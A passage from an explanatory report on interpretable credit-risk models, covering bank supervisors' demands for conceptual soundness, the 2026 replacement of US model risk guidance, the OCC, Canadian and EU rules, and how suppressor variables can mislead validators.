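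Tabular data can also contain inputs that are hard to interpret. A lender's model may give the exact contribution of an applicant's credit score, but the score is the output of another formula. An applicant who asks why the score was low needs an explanation of that formula too.

### What bank supervisors and lenders ask

Banks have to justify their models to supervisors as well as customers. Sudjianto and Zhang want a model to agree with business knowledge, which is part of what supervisors call conceptual soundness. They considered the difficulty of checking this a major obstacle to using dense networks for credit decisions.

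In 2021, two American documents supported this argument. Guidance from 2011 made conceptual soundness a central part of checking a model. In a newer handbook, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told examiners to consider whether banks took explainability into account when rating AI models.

Neither is still in force. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew the handbook and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators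 revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026).

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that it still covers other AI models. A NAM or GAMI-Net that predicts defaults would therefore fall within its scope. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* says the guidance keeps the main parts of the old approach, including independent validation, monitoring and documentation, but expects more scrutiny for models with more important uses. So banks still have a reason to want models they can check, but they can no longer cite the 2021 handbook as a reason to prefer interpretable ones.

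In November 2026, the OCC also gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI in areas including credit decisions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements. The framework focuses more on the consequences of a system's actions, its autonomy and the quality of human oversight than on its technical sophistication.

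From May 1, 2027, Canada's guideline on model risk will extend to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and will explicitly cover machine learning, according to Torys' *OSFI Updates And Expands Scope Of Guideline E-23 For AI Governance* (2025). The European AI Act, as Haufe and colleagues quote it, requires high-risk systems to let the organizations that use them "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement doesn't imply that a model has to be additive.

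Checking curves against business knowledge can cause mistakes when a model contains suppressors. Suppose careful people repay their loans, and savings depend on both carefulness and income. Of two applicants with the same savings, the one with the higher income has probably been less careful. An accurate model could therefore add to the predicted risk as income rises, even if income by itself is unrelated to repayment. A validator who expects higher income to lower risk might reject the model, or force the curve to slope the other way and make the predictions worse.
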